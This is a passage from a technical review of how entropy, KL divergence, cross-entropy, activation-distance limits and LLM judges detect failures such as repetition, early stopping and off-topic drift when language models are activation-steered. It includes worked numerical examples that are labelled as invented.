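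Hu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that too much intervention raises entropy, though they do not steer activations. Their method, Sparse Inference-time Alignment (SIA), changes the output distribution. It uses a second model, the value model, to estimate how good the answer will be if it continues with a given token. For each of the ten likeliest tokens, the new probability is proportional to

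p · exp(βV)

where p is the token's original probability, V is the value model's estimate and β controls the strength. (This β has nothing to do with the intercept in the surprise formula.) SIA intervenes only at steps where entropy exceeds a threshold, so lowering the threshold increases the share of steps it changes.

The researchers measured entropy in Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. Moderate intervention lowered average entropy toward that of the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Beyond a certain point, further intervention raised it again, which they call an entropy rebound. They attribute the rebound to the value model overriding the original model at steps where it had given one token nearly all the probability.

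The covariance rule from the previous section predicts this pattern, because adding βV to the logits favors tokens that the value model scores higher. In this invented example, the value model raises token B's logit by 3 relative to token A's.

| Step | Probabilities of A and B before | After | Entropy before (nats) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
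| Nearly certain | 0.97, 0.03 | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

The same push lowers entropy by 0.50 nats at the uncertain step and raises it by 0.53 at the nearly certain one. If SIA starts with the most uncertain steps, average entropy falls at first. When it reaches steps where one token already has most of the probability, entropy rises each time the value model scores a different token higher.

SIA samples only from the ten tokens that the original model gives the highest probability, so the entropy of its sampling distribution can't exceed log 10, or about 2.3 nats. The rebound therefore doesn't show that probability spread over many unsuitable tokens. The entropy may have risen because the language model scored one of two plausible words higher and the value model scored the other higher.

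Heavy intervention did not always make the answers worse, either. The table shows the three base models' average scores from a separate reward model trained to rate answer quality. Higher scores are better.

| Model and requests | No intervention | Every step | Uncertain steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary | 2.55 | 4.16 | 6.20 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 2.39 | 9.70 | 11.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary | −12.50 | 1.54 | 1.37 |
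| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful | −10.27 | 12.86 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmful | 3.67 | 15.95 | 15.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful | −23.34 | 1.34 | 0.95 |

On ordinary instructions, the two Qwen models did clearly better when SIA skipped the high-confidence steps. In the other four cases, intervening at every step worked slightly better. Across the paper's main experiments, performance usually peaked when SIA changed between 20% and 80% of the tokens.

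Lower entropy did not always mean better alignment either. As Hu and colleagues increased β from 0.5 to 4.0, entropy kept falling, but performance often levelled off or declined. They suggest that the higher β sharpened the distribution without improving its content. Choosing the β with the lowest entropy could therefore have produced worse answers than choosing a lower β.

For activation steering, the closest parallel is in cross-entropy. Herbster and colleagues measured how well the unsteered model, given instructions to behave well, predicted the steered text. With two of their methods, cross-entropy was lowest near the best steering strength. When a third method steered toward honesty, it moved the activations about three times as far, and cross-entropy rose at higher strengths. When it steered toward compassion, cross-entropy was again lowest near the best strength. These results resemble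 the rebound, but a high cross-entropy means only that the unsteered model gives the text a low probability. The steered model's own next-token entropy may have been low when it wrote the text.

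## Over-steering that leaves entropy low or normal

Steering can ruin text without raising entropy, so an alarm for high entropy is likely to miss repetition, early stopping, and fluent text that is off topic. The table gives an invented example of each for a model steered toward cooking and asked how to organise a closet. The entropies are also invented, to illustrate the expected pattern.

| Outcome | Answer | Entropy at the start, middle and end (nats) |
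|---|---|---|
| No steering | Take everything out, sort it into piles and give away what you never wear. | 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 |
| Repetition | Start with the spice rack, the spice rack, the spice rack, the spice rack, the spice rack | 0.8, 0.2, 0.01 |
| Early stopping | Start by | 0.4, then no further steps |
| Fluent drift | Heat the oil, add the onions and cook them gently until they soften. | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 |

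An alarm set at 1 nat would miss all three failures. Adding a lower limit would help only with repetition.

### Repetition collapse and truncation collapse

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines how steering breaks open-ended text from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It uses contrastive activation addition (CAA), a common method that derives the steering vector from contrasting examples. The paper divides the failures into repetition collapse and truncation collapse and sets a numerical criterion for each. Across seven behaviours related to AI alignment, collapse could begin abruptly, and the risk depended on the behaviour and the direction of steering as well as its strength. The abstract does not mention entropy or give the criteria, the steering strengths or the rates of collapse.

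Other work also suggests that the usable steering strength depends on direction. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B lost coherence at lower strengths when steered toward an extreme persona than when steered toward neutral answers. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested CAA on four models and concluded that its usable range depends on the model, behaviour, direction and layer.

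*Agent MechSuits* (2026), a study of steering in AI agents, defines the two kinds of collapse concretely. Its LLM judge counts a repetition loop when the agent repeats a sentence or phrase at least three times with hardly any change. It counts an abrupt truncation when an output breaks off mid-sentence and no later step produces a complete sentence. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) also counts an answer as a failure if it has not ended after 2,048 tokens.

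The available counts suggest that collapse can be rare at one steering strength and noticeable at twice that. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered stories toward or away from social events, with 100 stories per setting. Steering toward social events produced no degenerate stories at a strength of 16, but at 32 it produced 5 degenerate stories and 8 with disruptive repetition. Steering away from social events produced 3 degenerate stories at 16 and 1 at 32. These counts are too small to show which direction was riskier. No story stopped within its first 32 content tokens, and three ran to the length limit.

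In the ICML study, steering only the early tokens reduced collapse while preserving the effect of steering. Possibly the later text continues the trait established in the opening without being constantly pushed toward the same words. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) also found less repetition with less steering. On Llama 3.1 8B, full steering raised a measure of repeated three-token sequences from 0.01 to 0.12. At a setting of 0.2, on a scale from 0 (no steering) to 1 (full steering), the measure was 0.03.

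Early stopping is hard to detect from entropy. A model stops when it samples the end-of-text token, and a small rise in that token's probability can greatly shorten answers. If steering raises the probability from 0.1% to 2% at every step, the average length falls from 1,000 tokens to 50. But if the distribution over all other tokens has an entropy of 0.5 nats, the total entropy rises only from 0.51 to 0.59 nats. If steering instead makes the end-of-text token almost certain, entropy at the last step falls toward zero, as it may at the end of any complete answer.

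### How repetition lowers entropy

Each repeat makes the next one more likely. Researchers usually attribute this to induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the logit of the token that followed it. If "rack" followed "the spice" earlier in the text, they raise the logit of "rack" when "the spice" appears again, and each copy gives them another match. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2022 experiment in which Xu and colleagues repeated sentences artificially. The probability of another repeat rose almost steadily, then levelled off at a high value. The effect was stronger for sentences that the model already considered likely. Since steering makes words for the trait more likely, it may strengthen loops made of those words.

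Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, extended this experiment to eleven unsteered models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They repeated sentences up to 200 times and recorded q, the probability of the token that continues the loop, which they report as log-odds, log(q / (1 − q)). The table converts these log-odds to entropy, assuming that one other token has all the remaining probability. The last column gives how many more times a ten-token sentence would repeat on average if q stayed constant.

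| Log-odds | q | Entropy (nats) | Further copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.09 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.02 | 40 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.003 | 298 |

The median log-odds climbed steeply over the first few repeats. After 200 repeats, they ranged from 6 for Llama 3.2 3B to 18 for Gemma 2 9B. At 18, the entropy is below a millionth of a nat, and the model gives almost all the probability to one token at each step, even though the text is at its worst.

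Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured entropy directly in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*. They asked models to repeat a token between 2 and 512 times. Entropy fell as the number of repeats grew, and the models usually went past the requested number. Their theory, which has only an informal proof, predicts that entropy falls by at least a fixed amount per step while induction heads dominate. Entropy cannot fall at that rate for long because it cannot go below zero, so the downward trend has better support than the predicted rate.

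A single step in a loop may not look unusual. At log-odds of 6, the entropy is about 0.02 nats, the same as the median Asvin G. and Lindsey found for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's ordinary chat answers. A loop stands out only as an unbroken run of such steps. The average entropy of a whole answer can also mislead. If an answer has 50 sensible tokens at 0.5 nats followed by 450 looping tokens at 0.01 nats, its average is 0.06 nats, so it would pass a check for high entropy more easily than the sensible part alone.

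Top-p sampling can make a loop inescapable. With p set to 0.9, it discards every alternative once q, the probability of the token that continues the loop, reaches 0.9, so a 90% chance of continuing becomes 100%. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. Depending on the model, it took 5 to 71 repeats for half of the sentences to become locked at every position. At a locked position, entropy measured after truncation is exactly zero, although the model's untruncated distribution still has an entropy of at least 0.33 nats when q is 0.9.

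Sampling from the full distribution never locks, but it can still produce long loops. When Qwen3-4B was sampled without truncation, 53 of 360 structured outputs at a temperature of 0.6 looped until they reached the 3,000-token limit, as did 24 at a temperature of 1.

Entropy may rise briefly before a loop begins. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* also describes experiments by Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in which models under growing uncertainty moved from correct facts to invented ones, then to degenerate text, and finally to verbatim repetition. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that words such as "But" and "Wait" become more frequent just before reasoning models start to loop. The paper calls these words high-entropy tokens, but the count used a fixed list of words, so entropy at those steps could have been low. A high-entropy alarm might catch this phase in some answers,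 but it would stop firing once the loop had formed.

There is less evidence from steered models, and it is less consistent. An earlier study of emotion steering found that repetitive text was highly predictable to an external model, which fits the account above. In *Right Token, Right Time*, however, perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy per token) rose from 23.0 to 48.6 as repetition increased under full steering. Both figures are averages, so the text that did not repeat may have become much less predictable while the repetitive loops had low entropy.

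Repetition can also build up over a conversation. Herbster and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B over several turns and measured the share of four-token sequences that were repeated within each reply. When they steered against dismissive behaviour, the method that moved activations furthest raised this share from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn, while one of the gentler methods kept it stable. When they steered against dishonesty, the share stayed below 5% with every method.

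Models can loop without steering, so a loop does not prove that steering is at fault. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Editing 1 Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* that unsteered Gemma 4 models loop at rates of up to 95% when they have to produce long factual lists, such as all 88 constellations. A low-entropy alarm would detect this failure, but turning down a steering vector could not fix it.

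### The stable entropy hypothesis

Researchers linked low entropy to repetition before they studied it in steered models. In 2019, Holtzman and colleagues described how always choosing the most likely continuation produces dull, repetitive text, a problem they called degeneration. *The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding* (Arora, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2023) proposed that good text stays within a narrow band of entropy.

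The stable entropy band comes from running GPT-2 XL over human-written Wikipedia paragraphs. Entropy jumped from token to token, but its average, smoothed over a few steps, stayed nearly flat at a little under 3 nats. The band extends 1.5 standard deviations on either side of that average, so it is about 2 nats wide, and it covers roughly 87% of the values for human text. The stable entropy hypothesis is that a decoding method that mostly stays inside this band produces more coherent, less repetitive and more human-like text.

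Arora and colleagues compared many decoding settings. The more often a setting's entropy fell below the band, the more repetitive its text was (a correlation of 0.96). The more often entropy rose above the band, the fewer words the text shared with the true continuation (−0.93), which suggests that the text was less relevant. These correlations are across decoding settings, including extreme ones, so they do not show how well entropy identifies a bad individual answer. High-temperature sampling also flattens the distribution at every step, whereas a steering vector can move probability to other words without flattening it.

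One result shows that text can be poor even when its entropy is close to normal. The Mauve score in the table measures how closely a set of texts resembles human writing, with 1 as the best score.

| Text | Repetition score | Mauve | Steps outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token each time | 2.54 | 0.11 | 45% |
| Beam search | 2.66 | 0.14 | 59% |
| Beam search, repeats blocked | 0.67 | 0.48 | 17% |
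| Typical sampling | 0.51 | 0.70 | 13% |
| Human text | 0.61 | 1.00 | 14% |

Beam search keeps several candidate texts and looks for the most probable one. Blocking repeated three-token sequences brought its repetition and entropy close to human values, but its Mauve score remained well below that of typical sampling, which chooses tokens whose surprise is close to the entropy. Even when the model always chose the most likely token, more than half of the steps stayed inside the band.

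How often entropy falls too low also depends on the task. With beam search, entropy fell below the band at 59% of steps when GPT-2 XL continued Wikipedia text, but at 12% when another model summarised news and 8% when a third translated. A source text seems to make collapse less likely by constraining what can come next.

Later work found problems with using a fixed entropy band. Cao and colleagues showed that entropy rises over time when base models continue their own text. They also found that lowering the temperature brings entropy back toward the level of human text but makes the model worse at predicting that text. A model with normal entropy can therefore still have a poor next-token distribution. Chat models' ordinary answers often have entropies near zero, so a band based on web text would flag those answers as collapsed.

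### Why fluent drift can leave entropy normal

Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are, not whether the likely words are relevant. Steering can shift probability to off-topic words at every step of an answer without changing the entropy, just as probability moved from "mat" to "altar". The off-topic text then helps keep entropy normal, because once "Heat the oil" is in the answer about closets, "add the onions" is a sensible continuation even for the unsteered model. A paired comparison on this text could therefore show normal entropy in both models.

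Other measures based on token probabilities have a similar weakness. In *Steering at the Source*, perplexity did not fully track the loss of coherence, and a benchmark for following instructions missed its early stages. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) scored relevance and coherence separately. Average relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompting baselines. Coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with the baselines. Both scores were lower with steering, so coherent answers that lose the subject may be only part of the problem.

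In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused drift in five models by boosting an unrelated feature from a sparse autoencoder while the models explained 38 everyday and technical subjects. For each feature, they chose a strength at which the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored the attempts and looked for phrases such as "wait, that's not right", which mark a new attempt.

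Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability while being steered toward body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to probability. The first attempt scored 0. The second scored 75 and included a stray reference to Snell's law of optics. Llama-3.3-70B made a new attempt in 7.4% of steered answers and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%, and none of the models made a new attempt in 7,892 answers without steering.

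Most steered answers had no explicit correction, though the judge could not count models that returned to the subject without saying so. Off-topic text also seems easy to continue without a steering vector. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself only 7 to 13.5% of the time, although about 95% of those corrections succeeded. The steered model corrected itself 2 to 3% of the time and succeeded in about half of those cases.

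Self-correction was most common at steering strengths slightly below the one that gave a score of 30. Stronger steering led to repetition, so a sweep of increasing strengths can go from fluent drift to repetition without producing flat distributions in between. The researchers also used a repetition penalty, which probably left more fluent drift in their sample than steering without one would produce.

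Their metrics cover attempts and relevance scores, not entropy. Entropy would probably be ordinary during the off-topic passage and might spike where the model could either continue or restart. If the off-topic word has an 80% chance and "Wait" has 20%, entropy is 0.50 nats, compared with 0.06 when the off-topic word has a 99% chance. A sensitive alarm could go off just as the answer begins to recover.

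The model's activations may contain better information about drift than entropy does. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features linked to self-correction, which were 4.4 times as active in off-topic passages as in baseline answers. Setting these features to zero reduced the rate of new attempts from 7.4% to 5.5%. The researchers do not call them off-topic detectors, because about half were more active on off-topic text and the rest were less active.

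### Drift over long texts and conversations

Long texts often drift even without steering. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steered long stories so that the weather followed a planned course on the Beaufort wind scale. An LLM judge counted a passage as degenerate if it drifted from the story, became incoherent or started to sound like a chat assistant. The judge flagged 50% of passages without steering and 65% with steering at a constant strength. Narrative drift was common with every method, while incoherence rose most at constant strength. Prompting alone gave the lowest rate, 44%, but those stories followed the planned weather less closely.

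Entropy does sometimes rise when a conversation drifts. In *ERGO*, Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025) studied tasks in which the user reveals the requirements a little at a time, which often makes models lose track. Their program averages next-token entropy over each reply. If the average rises by more than a set amount from one turn to the next, the model rewrites all the user's messages as a single prompt and starts again.

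Rewriting the prompt could help regardless of what triggers it, so Khalid and colleagues compared entropy-based resets with random and regularly spaced ones on Llama 3.1 8B. On a task that required calls to software tools, entropy-based resets raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for random resets and 8.5 for regular ones, and used fewer resets than either. On database queries, entropy-based resets raised accuracy by 40.0 points, compared with 26.1 for regular ones, but used 96 resets instead of 44, which could explain the larger gain. The tool-calling result is therefore better evidence that entropy helps choose when to reset, though each test used only 50 questions and no steering.

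A trigger based on the change in entropy from one turn to the next can miss gradual drift. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off over many turns and that reminders of the goal reduced it. Once drift has levelled off, entropy may barely change between turns even if the conversation is still far from its goal.

Some conversations may drift toward low entropy. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns. Each model's conversations started from a shared opening and moved toward a region of meaning characteristic of that model. The paper also cites Anthropic's observation that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols, with an extremely narrow vocabulary. Such text is probably easy to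 predict, even when it has moved far from the original subject.

No published study appears to measure next-token entropy and semantic drift together as steering gets stronger. In an appendix on entropy and semantic coherence, Becker and colleagues associate an "entropy gap" with repetitive or incoherent text, but their comparison relies on the mislabelled accuracies. Jafari and colleagues recorded branching factors and coherence scores at many steering strengths. However, their texts began with "I think" and had no assigned subject, so a fluent passage about London could not count as off topic.

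## Measures to read alongside entropy

Entropy stays the same when two tokens swap probabilities, even if a wrong word becomes more likely than the right one. For example, steering could swap the probabilities of "Paris" and "Madrid" after "The capital of France is".

| Next word | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.9000 | 0.0001 |
| a | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| located | 0.0499 | 0.0499 |
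| Madrid | 0.0001 | 0.9000 |

Entropy is 0.40 nats in both columns, but the KL divergence between them is 8.19 nats. When two tokens with probabilities a and b swap, the other tokens contribute nothing to the KL divergence, which is

(a − b) log(a / b)

The KL divergence here is 0.8999 × 9.10, or about 8.19 nats. If "Madrid" had started with a probability of 0.01, the same swap would give only 4.0 nats, although the answer would be just as wrong. KL divergence measures how far steering has changed the model's next-token distribution, not whether the new word is right.

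### KL divergence from the unsteered model

Computing KL during generation takes as much computation as a live paired comparison. KL is also asymmetric: D(steered‖unsteered) is large when steering makes unlikely tokens likely, while D(unsteered‖steered) is large when it makes likely tokens unlikely (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026, *The Information Geometry of Softmax*).

D(steered‖unsteered) is more sensitive to flattening, and D(unsteered‖steered) is more sensitive to collapse. For example, if steering flattens the probabilities of two tokens from 0.999 and 0.001 to 0.5 each, D(steered‖unsteered) is 2.76 nats and D(unsteered‖steered) is 0.69 nats. If steering instead collapses the probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.999 and 0.001, the two values are swapped.

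Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, used D(unsteered‖steered) to rule out steering strengths that were too high. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and tried to change the answer to another state's capital by suppressing internal features for the original state and amplifying features for the new one by a factor M, normally 20. An attempt succeeded if the new capital appeared in the continuation.

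Of 30 attempts, 7 succeeded, all with a KL below 12, and all 11 attempts with a KL of 12 or more failed. (If the unit is nats, a KL of 12 means steering has cut the probabilities of the expected tokens to about 6 millionths of their former values, as a geometric average.) Birardi and Paulo call this cutoff a reliable veto, but 11 failures out of 11 are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 24%. They also seem to have chosen the cutoff using the same 30 attempts.

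A KL below 12 is weak evidence of success. Of the 19 attempts below this cutoff, 12 were marked as failures, although 3 of those gave a correct answer that the scoring missed, such as "St. Paul" for "Saint Paul".

The veto also provides a way to choose a lower strength:

1. Steer at M = 20 and measure KL at the first generated token.
2. If KL is 12 or more, measure it at one other strength and fit a line, KL = aM + b.
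3. Find the strength at which the line reaches 12, which is (12 − b) / a, and steer again at 80% of that strength, rounded down.
4. If b is already above 12, stop trying to steer this pair of states.

A line fitted the measurements well for eight of ten pairs (R² above 0.93), but each fit used only three strengths. For Florida to Oklahoma, a was 0.263 and b was 10.06. That gives a KL of 15.3 at M = 20, and the line reaches 12 at M = 7.4, so the rule gives M = 5. This looks like a good choice, because attempts to reach Oklahoma's capital at M = 20 typically began with "AddTagHelper", a fragment of computer code, and lowering M to 5 fixed 37 of 42 failed attempts. For Indiana to Arkansas, the rule gives M = 14, although the reported success came at M = 5.

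At the other extreme, they tried strengths of 50, 100 and 200 on 80 near misses and got no new successes. At 200, one amplified word typically dominated the text. KL levelled off above about 50, as expected if the output approaches the fixed limit that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived. In this range, KL is no longer useful for telling bad strengths from worse ones, and entropy may be low because one word has most of the probability.

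The veto can also let a fluent wrong answer through. When the researchers tried to redirect Vermont to Kansas, the model named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas but not its capital. The fitted KL for this pair is only about 10 at M = 20. Changing the steering strength did not help, apparently because the amplified features represented Kansas cities in general rather than Topeka.

### Why successful steering raises KL

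Steering has to change the distribution in order to work, so some KL is unavoidable. If it raises the total probability of words for the trait from s to t, then D(steered‖unsteered) is at least

t log(t / s) + (1 − t) log((1 − t) / (1 − s))

Raising that probability from 0.001 to 0.9 therefore requires a KL of at least 5.9 nats, even if the relative probabilities of the other tokens stay the same.

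Park and colleagues show how to separate the intended change from other changes. In their example, the text so far is "He is my", and the goal is to shift from male words to female ones. Ideally, probability moves from "father" to "mother", and the probability of "friend" stays the same. The probabilities below are invented, and the KL divergence is D(steered‖unsteered).

| | Unsteered | Clean shift | Leaky shift |
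|---|---|---|---|
| father | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| mother | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.095 |
| friend | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.900 |
| KL from the change of gender | 0 | 1.59 | 0.27 |
| KL from other changes | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Total KL (nats) | 0 | 1.59 | 0.82 |

The clean shift has almost twice the total KL of the leaky one, so picking the one with the lower total would mean picking the worse intervention. The off-target part is the KL between the distributions after merging "father" and "mother" into a single entry. The on-target part is the KL of the split between the two words, multiplied by their combined probability after steering.

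Real steering can leak in this way. Park and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B a sentence ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and" and steered toward third-person verbs. Ordinary steering, which added the direction found by a linear classifier, on the way moved much of the probability to the unrelated word "to". Their method, dual steering, moved it directly from verbs such as "maintain" to verbs such as "maintains". They prove that dual steering changes the off-target distribution as little as possible if the classifier is exact and the distribution splits neatly into on-target and off-target parts. Making that split requires a list of matching words, which is easy to write for verb forms but not for a trait such as joy.

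Another way to isolate side effects is to measure KL on prompts unrelated to the trait. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) did this with 50 prompts. The table covers four of the concepts tested on Gemma-2-2B.

| Concept | Length of vector | Rise in target word's probability | KL on unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal or bird | 57.8 | 0.132 | 0.010 |
| Metal or wood | 132.8 | 0.167 | 0.062 |
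| Arithmetic | 149.0 | 0.118 | 0.060 |
| Even or odd | 13.9 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

Across 27 concepts, the length of the vector and the KL on unrelated prompts had a rank correlation of 0.96. The side effects thus depended mostly on the vector's length, which one can calculate before generating any text. The benefit was less closely tied to length. The arithmetic vector caused six times as much KL as the one for mammals and birds but raised its target word's probability slightly less. The vector for even and odd numbers caused very little KL because it had almost no effect.

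All the KL values in the table are far below those that Birardi and Paulo measured on the steered prompts. The correlation therefore holds for mild steering but may not extend to steering strong enough to ruin the text.

### Cross-entropy of the steered text

A comparison that uses fewer resources is to run the unsteered model once over a finished answer and calculate the answer's cross-entropy. If the steered model samples from its full distribution at temperature 1, the expected value at each step is the steered model's entropy plus the KL divergence D(steered‖unsteered). Cross-entropy therefore rises when the steered distribution flattens and when it moves away from the unsteered one. Subtracting the recorded entropy estimates the average KL divergence without storing two full distributions.

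Both terms can become small in repetitive text, because after a few copies of a phrase the steered and unsteered models both assign high probability to another. A long loop can therefore bring an answer's average cross-entropy below that of sensible text, just as it lowers the average entropy.

Herbster and colleagues calculated cross-entropy over only the first 50 tokens, so that long and short answers would be comparable. A loop that begins at token 100 therefore doesn't affect the result. They also instructed the unsteered model to behave well and the steered model to lie or be dismissive. Their cross-entropy thus measures how closely an answer resembles one from a well-behaved model, which depends on the answer's honesty as well as its fluency.

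In their results for Qwen3.6-27B, two of the methods for steering toward honesty left cross-entropy near the level of unsteered dishonest answers. At the best settings, an LLM judge still rated coherence at 92 and 93 out of 100, compared with 95 for the well-behaved model. The honesty scores were only 66 and 54, compared with 94. The high cross-entropy probably reflects the remaining dishonesty more than any damage to the language.

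Many steering papers report perplexity instead of entropy. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), perplexity changed little at steering strengths of 0.4 to 0.6 and became much worse only from 0.8. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations instead of adding a vector, also measures how much perplexity jumps between neighbouring angles. Text became gibberish more often in the plane of rotation with higher perplexity and larger jumps.

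A fixed limit on perplexity does not transfer between studies. *Selective Steering* (2026) treats a perplexity above 2.0 as a sign of instability or collapse. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports average perplexities from 2.7 to 27.5 for six steered models, so a limit of 2.0 would flag every setting tested in that study, including the ones that worked well.

### Distance of activations from their usual range

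Vogels and colleagues check the model's activations instead of its output. They reason that text is likely to stay coherent if steering keeps the activations in the range that the model reaches naturally when it shows the target behaviour.

1. Collect prompts on which the model does and does not show the behaviour without steering, and record the activation at the last token of each.
2. Reduce these activations to the few directions in which they vary most. The researchers kept enough directions to account for 40% of the variance.
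3. Measure how far each activation with the behaviour lies from the average of its group, and set the limit at the 95th percentile.
4. During generation, use the largest steering strength that keeps the activation within the limit.

The measure in step 3 is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where μ is the average and Σ the covariance matrix. It counts distance in standard deviations, so a push of a given length counts for less in a direction where activations naturally vary a lot.

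Step 4 only requires solving a quadratic equation. Suppose two directions remain, both measured in standard deviations from the average. The activation is at (−2, 0), the steering vector is (1, 1), and the limit on the squared distance is 6. The squared distance after steering is (α − 2)² + α², so the largest allowed strength is 1 + √2, or about 2.41. If the activation starts at (−6, 0) instead, no strength brings it within the limit. The method then uses the strength that minimizes the squared distance, α = 3, where the squared distance is 18. Because the method still steers when the activation stays out of range, a monitor could raise an alarm in that case.

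This check adds little computation because it needs no second run of the model. Vogels and colleagues compared their method with MERA, which also adapts the steering strength to each token but has no distance limit. On requests designed to test refusal, Gemma-2-2B's text often collapsed under MERA, with an average perplexity of 18.1, and steering corrected only 1% of the answers that lacked the desired behaviour. With the distance limit, perplexity was 7.9 and steering corrected 92%. A fixed strength of 1 did about as well, with a perplexity of 6.9 and 93% corrected, so a well-chosen constant was enough on these prompts.

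The researchers blame the collapse on MERA's higher average strength (0.28, compared with 0.12 for their own method). But MERA also averaged 0.28 on questions about immediate rewards, where its perplexity was only 3.9, so strength alone cannot explain the collapse. Distance from the usual range might explain it. Comparing that distance in collapsed and coherent answers would test this directly.

Some coherent text comes from activations far outside the usual range. When Herbster and colleagues steered Qwen3.6-27B toward honesty by adding a fixed vector, the strongest setting moved activations about 50 standard deviations along the steering direction. The judge still rated coherence at 93. (The scale may exaggerate the distance, because it seems to come from averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens.)

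The check can also miss damage, because it keeps only 40% of the activations' variance and cannot detect movement in the discarded directions. Its limit is also based on activations at the last token of each prompt, and activations in the middle of an answer may have a different range.

### Repetition, length and similarity to the prompt

Some failures, such as repetition, are easy to measure from the text alone, without a model. A repetition rate is the share of short word or token sequences that have already occurred in the text. If "the spice rack" appears ten times in a row, the 30 words contain 27 four-word sequences but only 3 different ones, so 89% are repeats. The rate is misleadingly good for random gibberish, which rarely repeats itself, and misleadingly bad for song lyrics, tables and some computer code.

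Repetition measures need a baseline in long conversations. Herbster and colleagues counted sentences that closely resembled earlier ones and four-token sequences that had appeared in earlier replies. Both counts rose even without steering, because each new reply had more text to match. *Selective Steering* combines a repetition rate with a check for characters from other writing systems, which can catch some gibberish that does not repeat.

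Answer length is another simple signal. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B toward compassion with a fixed vector, average length rose from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at strengths of 4 and above. They cut all answers off at 1,024 tokens, so most answers at those strengths must have reached or nearly reached the limit. The same method did not lengthen answers on Qwen3.6-27B, and length stayed stable when they steered Llama toward honesty. A sudden change in length is worth investigating, but answers of normal length can still be poor.

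To detect drift, one can convert the prompt and the answer to vectors with a sentence-embedding model and calculate their cosine similarity. This requires only a small extra model. But an answer that repeats the question would score very well, and a correct one-word answer might score badly. For the question "What is the capital of France?", "Madrid" would probably score about as well as "Paris", since both are European capitals.

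Comparing the steered answer with an unsteered one avoids some of these problems but requires generating a second answer. Herbster and colleagues matched each sentence of the steered answer to its closest counterpart in the well-behaved model's answer, then matched each sentence of that answer to its closest counterpart in the steered one. If the steered answer stops early, it may score well in the first direction but poorly in the second, because much of the other answer has no good match. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3, for example, have a harmonic mean of only 0.45. On Llama, this similarity peaked at layers 23 to 26 for honesty, and the judge's scores were best at layer 26. For compassion, where they compared whole answers, both measures were best at layer 29.

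### LLM judges

An LLM judge can detect more kinds of failure than any of these formulas, but it takes much more compute. Herbster and colleagues used a judge with 120 billion parameters to assess a model with 70 billion. The judge scored finished answers, so it could not prevent a bad token.

A judge should score the trait and the quality of the text separately. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measured how often a steered Qwen3.5-27B gave misaligned answers to 313 harmful requests. The rate was low at weak strengths because steering had little effect, and low at high strengths because the text was incoherent. Only the coherence scores distinguished the two cases. From strength 3 to strength 5, the share of answers scoring above 50 out of 100 for coherence fell from 20% to 1%, and the average score fell from 26.4 to 4.3.

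Researchers also use coherence scores to choose a steering strength. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, in units of the typical size of the activations. For each of 40 features, it kept the highest strength at which the incoherence score was no more than 10%.

The meaning of a coherence score depends on the judge's instructions. Herbster and colleagues asked their judge to consider relevance as well as grammar and structure, so a low score could mean either gibberish or fluent text on the wrong subject. They also gave their honesty judge the facts that the answer should disclose. Without those facts, a judge may accept a fluent answer that is made up.

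To check the scores, the judge also compared pairs of answers and chose the better one. These comparisons ranked the steering strengths in nearly the same order as the absolute scores. This suggests that the results do not depend on the scoring scale, but the same judge made both assessments and could have repeated its errors.

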